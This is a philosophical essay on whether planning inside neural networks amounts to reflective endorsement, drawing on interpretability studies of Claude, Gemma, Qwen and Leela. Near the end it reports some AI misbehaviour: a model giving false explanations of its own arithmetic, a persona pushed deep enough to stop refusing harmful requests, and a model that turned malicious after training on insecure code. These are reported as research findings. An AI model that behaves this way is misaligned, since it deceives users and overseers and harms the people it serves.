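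This suggests that the brain can handle a language-like format without much of the grammar of natural language. But the men had acquired language normally before their injuries, and written sums have their own notation. Arithmetic also doesn't require thinking about thoughts. An earlier paper by Varley, Siegal and Want (2001) is more relevant because it reports that severe grammatical impairment need not destroy theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts to others. Bermúdez includes this ability among those that depend on language.

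Some people with normal language report little or no inner speech, a condition that Nedergaard and Lupyan call anendophasia. They compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and judging whether words rhymed, but the groups did about equally well at switching between tasks. Bernués and Jorba note that the disadvantage disappeared in people who talked aloud as they worked. They argue that the condition could hardly have gone unnoticed for so long if it left people unable to reflect.

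That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't rule out that reflection needs sentences, since people with little inner speech can still talk or write. The memory result may matter more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Munroe argues that people often need inner speech to hold an intermediate result, such as a number they have to carry in a sum. If so, having little inner speech might make a long assessment of a motive harder without affecting a quick one. Nedergaard and Lupyan didn't test whether people could assess their own motives.

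Rats have no language, yet they seem to represent alternatives before they choose. At a fork in a maze, a rat will sometimes pause and look one way and then the other. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus, where many cells normally fire only when the animal is in a particular place. While a rat was at the fork, cells for places ahead of it fired, first along one path and then along the other. Kay and colleagues (2020) found that such activity could switch between two possible paths about eight times a second, even while the rats were running.

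Rats also seem to evaluate the paths. Van der Meer and Redish (2009) found that cells in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also become active at decision points, before the rat has reached any reward. An animal can therefore represent several options, and perhaps what each is worth, without speaking or being able to report any of it. But the rat is choosing where to look for food, and none of these recordings shows it considering whether to act on its hunger.

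To test whether people can reflect without words, researchers would have to separate how someone views a desire from how they view its consequences. They could use pictures to offer smokers with severe aphasia two treatments that both protect the lungs, only one of which also removes the craving. Smokers who would still pay more to lose the craving, even if cigarettes were free and the craving caused them no discomfort, would seem to object to the desire itself. Because these smokers had language before their aphasia, the test would show whether people need sentences while they reflect, but not whether they need sentences to learn to reflect.

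## Whether internal planning counts as evaluative deliberation

If reflection doesn't require words, a network could in principle reflect in its activations without writing anything down. The experiments on planning give good evidence that networks meet some of the requirements for this, but almost none that they meet the rest.

| Case | Represents an outcome early? | Does that change the steps? | Compares options by worth? | Assesses its own aims? |
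|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No evidence |
| Chess (Leela without search) | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes | Scores moves by merit, but may not compare where they lead | No evidence |
| Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Roughly, by which route connects first | No evidence |
| Repeat or switch (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Yes, the strategy before the letter | Yes | Not shown | No evidence |
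| Violated preference (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Registers a conflict with the option it prefers | Unclear |

The last case differs from the others because the model was reacting to an answer that researchers had already written for it, so it had no outcome to plan for.

### A measure of preference inside a language model

The rhyme experiments found no quantity that tracked how good a candidate was, apart from the features for the words themselves. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found something like it for choices between tasks. They repeatedly offered the open models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one the model did. From these choices they worked out a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily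 the model chooses it. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the activations $x$ at the end of the task's text:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b.$$

The vector $w$ is called the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the topic was also new, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate network that only encodes what a text is about did worse, so the subject of the task doesn't fully explain the correlation. The predictions also changed with the model's preferences. After the instruction "you adore cheese", tasks involving cheese scored higher.

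In Gemma, the researchers added the vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. The vector was only 6 per cent as long as a typical activation, but the model chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the signs. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The probe read preferences best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23.

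This meets much of the test suggested earlier for "rabbit" and "habit", because one quantity covers very different options and changing it changes the choice. But nobody has traced how the model gets from two values to one decision. The researchers also derived the utilities entirely from the model's choices, so the vector may measure how strongly a task attracts the model, not how worthwhile the model judges it to be. Watson's squash player would also briefly have a high "utility" for smashing his racquet into his opponent's face, without judging it worthwhile.

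### "Rabbit" or "habit" under the four theories

Suppose Haiku ends the carrot couplet with "rabbit". According to Nainani and colleagues, the line would have ended in "a powerful habit" if researchers had suppressed "rabbit". Would choosing "rabbit" over "habit" count as endorsing anything?

On Frankfurt's account, internal planning wouldn't count as evaluative deliberation. The pull towards each word is at most a first-order desire, and researchers have found nothing in the model that evaluates the pull itself. Haiku would be what Frankfurt calls a wanton about its rhymes, however far ahead it planned them. If a user wanted a verse for a condolence card, the model might have one inclination towards a neat comic rhyme, such as "rabbit", and another towards something plain. A second-order volition would be a state that is about these inclinations and favours acting on the second, in this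 poem and in others with quite different words. A mechanism that merely weakened comic rhymes wouldn't be enough, just as one Sokoban route that suppresses another doesn't evaluate it.

Watson's account is easier to satisfy, because his agent starts from what is worth doing and needn't consider its desires first. Haiku would need to judge which couplet was better, and sometimes act on that judgement even when it was more strongly inclined towards the other. For instance, "rabbit" might be more active, but the model might judge "habit" better and write that. The judgement would also have to belong to a wider set of values. If the same standards explained why the model avoids a joke in a condolence card and why it won't write a cruel verse about a classmate, they would begin to look like Watson's valuational system.

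For Korsgaard, the model would have to hold back from writing "rabbit" and consider whether its inclination to write the word was a reason to do so. The answer would depend on how the act and its end fit together. Changing the last word of a line to make it rhyme is fine if the user asked for a couplet, but wrong if the user asked for an exact copy of somebody else's poem. The model would need to tell these cases apart by a principle that came from how it valued itself, perhaps as an honest assistant. The couplet experiment does not test whether the model does this.

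Bratman's theory of planning fits the case best. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that the "rabbit" feature fulfils essential functions of an intention, because it forms before the action, directs it and causes the result it represents. On this view, the words "like a" are a means to an already selected end, much as the cab is for Bratman's traveller. Iwan Williams compared two kinds of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. The abstract on PhilPapers reports many similarities to human intentions and some important differences.

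The couplet shows one possible difference. At the newline, Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit", but it can't end the line with both. The two words are therefore more like the targets in Bratman's linked video games, or options in an open question, than like two intentions at that point. To test whether the model had settled on one word, researchers could insert a few words that suit "habit" better, such as "His hunger was becoming a". A settled plan should often survive a small disturbance like this and give way to a larger one.

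Even if Haiku had a settled plan, that would only make it a planner. For endorsement in Bratman's sense, it would also need a policy about what to treat as a reason, for example that a neat rhyme counts for a lot in comic verse and for little in a letter of condolence. It would have to apply this policy consistently, and the policy would have to fit with its other policies.

### The case for resemblance

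Many philosophers define beliefs, desires and intentions by what they do, whether they take the form of sentences, patterns of neurons or sets of activations. Accordingly, Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines language models' internal representations and dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on a wide range of accounts, language agents can have beliefs and desires. These agents use a language model to form and act on plans, and they store their beliefs and desires as English text. The argument therefore supports defining mental states by their role, but it doesn't show that unwritten states play the same role. Evidence for that has to come from experiments that change activations.

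*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an agent that acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those states must make the difference to what it does. List's test for each condition is whether it is part of a good explanation of the system's behaviour. The repeat-or-switch experiment is some evidence that Sonnet 4.5 meets the last condition, since swapping the strategies in its activations reversed its choice.

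List's conditions don't include endorsement, so Frankfurt's wanton could meet them as long as he wasn't acting under compulsion. List gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List replies that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning values he was not prepared to abandon. List thinks the choice needs this open alternative to be free, while an endorsement theorist is more interested in how Luther relates to his values. A network could therefore have free will in List's sense without having reflected on anything.

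The best evidence that internal planning resembles evaluative deliberation comes from the reflection training of Claude Haiku 4.5. The training made the model's reports on planted bugs more honest, mainly through words such as "honestly" that were active internally before it wrote anything. Suppose an accountant is about to slightly misstate a figure, briefly senses that this would be dishonest, and writes the true figure instead. Most people would say she acted on a value, even though she said nothing to herself. The model's case is similar because unspoken evaluative concepts affect what it does. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long think models may also use the J-space to check whether an intended action meets their principles.

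Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match internal features to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to settle whether a model has them. Their argument implies that the word "honestly" stands for a value only if the model behaves as if it held that value across many situations, even if the feature has the right label and affects one kind of report. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model would behave this way, because language models may adapt their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. If a change in a prompt's layout could stop the model from being honest, it would be odd to say that honesty was its standard.

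This is a good reason to want more behavioural evidence, but behaviour alone can't show whether a model is deliberating. A model that had learned to associate hidden instructions with disclosure might be just as honest as one that had judged each case. Telling them apart requires both behavioural evidence and evidence about the model's internals.

### The case against

The networks did not evaluate the standards they were applying in any of the planning experiments. Haiku chose a word that rhymed, but nothing suggests that it evaluated whether the line should rhyme, and Leela never evaluates whether it should try to win.

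People rarely question their aims while they plan, either. A chess player calculating a knight sacrifice isn't also wondering whether chess is worth her time, but she could, and that is enough on the reading of Korsgaard that requires only a capacity. The objection is therefore much stronger against Leela and the Sokoban agents than against Claude. No one has found anything in the game-playing networks that they could use to judge their aim. A language model represents many standards that can conflict, such as kindness and candour, so it at least has something to judge an aim by, though Haiku had no reason to do so when writing the couplet.

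Another objection is that when Leela gives a sacrifice a high score, the evaluation comes from the searches in its training data, and Leela has not weighed the move itself. Similarly, a student who had memorised her teacher's marks for a hundred essays could rank them correctly without having judged any of them.

But people also rely on evaluations they made earlier, and often on ones they never made themselves. The woman who gives no weight to her wish for revenge doesn't work out each time why revenge is petty, and she may have learned that view from her parents. Watson admitted that his account can't rule out standards that someone else instilled. If inherited standards disqualified a network, they would also disqualify many people.

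A system's ability to reconsider an evaluation that has gone wrong matters more. The woman can notice that her policy is making her a pushover and revise it. Leela's late layers favour safe moves, which makes it reject some winning sacrifices, and researchers, rather than Leela itself, corrected this by steering. Haiku 4.5 is an intermediate case. It wrote the reflections that later changed its behaviour and fitted them to particular transcripts, but Anthropic supplied the principles, and the model had no say in whether to train on the results.

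The unvoiced "BUT" in Sonnet 4.5 raises a different objection, which is that a signal can't be an endorsement or a rejection if it changes nothing.

Put that way, the objection is too strong, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict also takes the drug. But her second-order volition would make her stop if the craving weakened. Nobody has looked for a comparable effect in Sonnet 4.5, so there's no evidence that the signal has one. Researchers could vary how firmly the inserted text commits the model, from "Option B" down to "I can see the appeal of Option B". If the model backed out more often as the commitment weakened, and if removing "BUT" stopped it from doing so, the signal would resemble the addict's volition much more closely.

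### Whether constant time per token rules out reasoning

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. If this argument worked, it would settle whether internal planning counts as evaluative deliberation.

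Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one if the theorem follows, but may never end if it doesn't. No fixed amount of time is therefore enough for every case. A model that has to answer in one token will still answer, and just as quickly for a hard theorem as for an easy one.

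Strictly speaking, the work per token isn't constant, because each new token attends to a longer text. The number of layers is, and that is what the argument needs. Suppose that a problem of size $n$ requires at least $T(n)$ steps that have to follow one another, and that each of a network's $L$ layers can do at most $k$ of them. A single forward pass can then solve the problem only if

$$T(n) \le kL.$$

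If $T(n)$ keeps growing, the network will fail on problems beyond some size, but it may still be reasoning on smaller ones. Similarly, a person who has two seconds to answer can reason properly about a short proof even though she can't check a long one.

A single pass can contain several steps, as in Opus 4.5's silent arithmetic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a network without loops can do anything a recurrent network can, for as many steps as it has layers. The Sokoban agents are recurrent networks and can work longer on harder problems, but standard language models have no such loop.

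A language model can also spread its computation over many tokens. At each layer, a later token can read what the network computed for earlier tokens, but only from the layers below. By Beckmann and Butlin's figures, the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This lets the model do a great deal of work in parallel. But information in the activations only moves up through the layers, so extra tokens don't allow a longer chain of unwritten steps. The chain gets longer only when the model writes something that depends on a result, though it needn't write the result out in full. For example, writing "an" instead of "a" gives later steps some information about the noun to come.

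Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the reply that models can write out their reasoning. They say that this changes the prompt or the training, and so changes the problem. Their answer isn't convincing as a claim about what models can do, because a model that writes a longer chain of thought for a harder theorem no longer takes constant total time, and it is still the same model. But it is quite a good point about silent reflection, because written steps aren't internal.

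The paper also reported tests of planning. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems without a worked example, but only one of 600 when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was retrieving plans it had seen. The scores are from models now far out of date, and they don't depend on the argument about time.

The limit on depth restricts endorsement but doesn't rule it out. Checking one motive against one standard might take only a few steps. Korsgaard's lawyer asks a series of questions, each of which depends on the answer to the last. A single pass might be able to reach the first verdict or two, but questioning that can continue for as long as the agent sees reason to would eventually have to pass through written tokens.

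### Reflection that the model could report but doesn't

So far, reflection has been treated as something a model either writes down or does silently. The J-space doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its contents are unspoken but ready to be put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how closely this content is tied to what the model can report. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before the model answered, they replaced its representation of the item with that of another. The part of the representation inside the J-space made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping only this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

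A model can also use information without being able to report it in this way. When the model had to continue a sentence that needed an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" was absent from its J-space. The word appeared there when the model was asked which part of speech would come next.

A model could therefore write an assessment down, hold it in a form it could report, or use it in a form it couldn't report. If "reflection" means something the agent could put into words if asked, the J-space is the place to look for it, and Leela doesn't qualify because it can't report anything. If only the functional role matters, even an assessment the model couldn't report could count, though it would be much harder to find.

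Content can be reportable without having the structure that Bermúdez requires for thinking about a thought. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models impose more structure than the lens detects. A few activations are very strong and most are near zero, which Dehaene and Naccache see as a hint of this structure because they would expect the same pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. The pattern is far from enough to establish that the content has a grammar.

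Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models think in words because words are all they can produce, and perhaps because words are most of what they receive. They predict that a model which also generates images might develop a visual part to its workspace. If they are right, the link between silent reasoning and words in Claude is weak evidence about whether reflection in general depends on language.

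Reportable content is useful in practice because researchers can ask the model about it. They could stop a model just before a decision, ask what is influencing its choice and whether it approves of that influence, and let an identical copy continue without being asked. If changing one concept in the J-space altered both the model's answer and the copy's behavior, the answer and the behavior would probably share a source. The answer alone would be weak evidence, because models also produce plausible but false explanations, as Haiku did when it reported carrying the 1 in an addition problem.

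### Whose assessment it is

For a motive to be an agent's own, the agent must also be the one who assesses it. A friend's disapproval of the addict's craving isn't the addict's second-order volition. With language models, it is unclear who the agent would be. The network can produce text for many characters, and developers train it to speak by default as one of them, a helpful assistant. When "BUT" or "honestly" becomes active, the assessment might belong to the network or to the Assistant character.

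The preference vector seems to represent the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play an evil persona and compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions of the same tasks. The harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower on average when the model played the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil persona. The same vector also steered the choices of every other character they tried, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for all of them. They found no clear sign of underlying preferences that stayed the same across characters.

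A novelist does something similar when she works out what a villain would enjoy, but she uses her own values to decide whether to write the book. If a network has no values of its own, only its characters could reflectively endorse anything. The search covered a handful of personas in fairly small models, so it doesn't rule out that networks have such values.

Training has given the Assistant's point of view a special place in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and was no longer in pain. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, words such as "unsafe" and "WARNING" were active while the model was still processing the message. With a normal dose, "safe" was active instead. The base model represented only things like "pain" and "now". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the workspace exists before post-training but gains a particular point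 of view only through post-training.

Beckmann and Butlin found a result that seems to conflict with this. In a small test on Qwen 3 32B, they measured the model's activations along a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. While the model read the user's messages, these measurements hardly depended on which character was answering. They suggest that the model uses the direction to represent the user at those points. Both results could be right, because the test used a different model and a single conversation, and a model might assess a dose as the Assistant would without that direction being active.

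A model's character persists partly through stored activations that the transcript doesn't contain. These could restore the character if it lapses whenever the user is speaking. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. Before the edit, Qwen answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" all ten times. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times.

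They consider three answers to the question of where a mind would be, if there is one:

- the model as it runs through one conversation
- the stretch of a conversation in which one character is active
- the machinery in the model that produces a given character, in whatever conversation it appears

They don't choose between these, and others reject all three. Jonathan Birch, whose view they discuss, thinks too little connects one forward pass to the next for anything to persist through a conversation.

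What would count as endorsement depends on whether the agent is the model in a given conversation or each character it plays. Suppose a conversation pushes a model from the Assistant persona into an evil one. If the agent is the model in that conversation, it has reversed its standards without questioning them, and on Bratman's account it governs itself poorly over time. If each character is a separate agent, neither has changed its mind, and each may be consistent.

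In ordinary, shallow role play, the Assistant's standards still seem to determine what the model will do. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not. This fits the finding that the concepts "disclaimer" and "fictional" become active when Claude plays a part.

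Those standards can be fragile. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code gave none. Conditioning can change people's values too, but a person who endorses honesty would usually object to treatment that would make her a liar. Researchers could test whether a model would object in a similar way by describing two sets of training data to it, one of which would make it less honest, and letting it choose. The Assistant would probably say that it preferred the other set, since that is what an assistant is supposed to say. Its choice would be stronger evidence if the descriptions were misleading and it still chose according to the data's actual effect, which it would have to work out from the examples.
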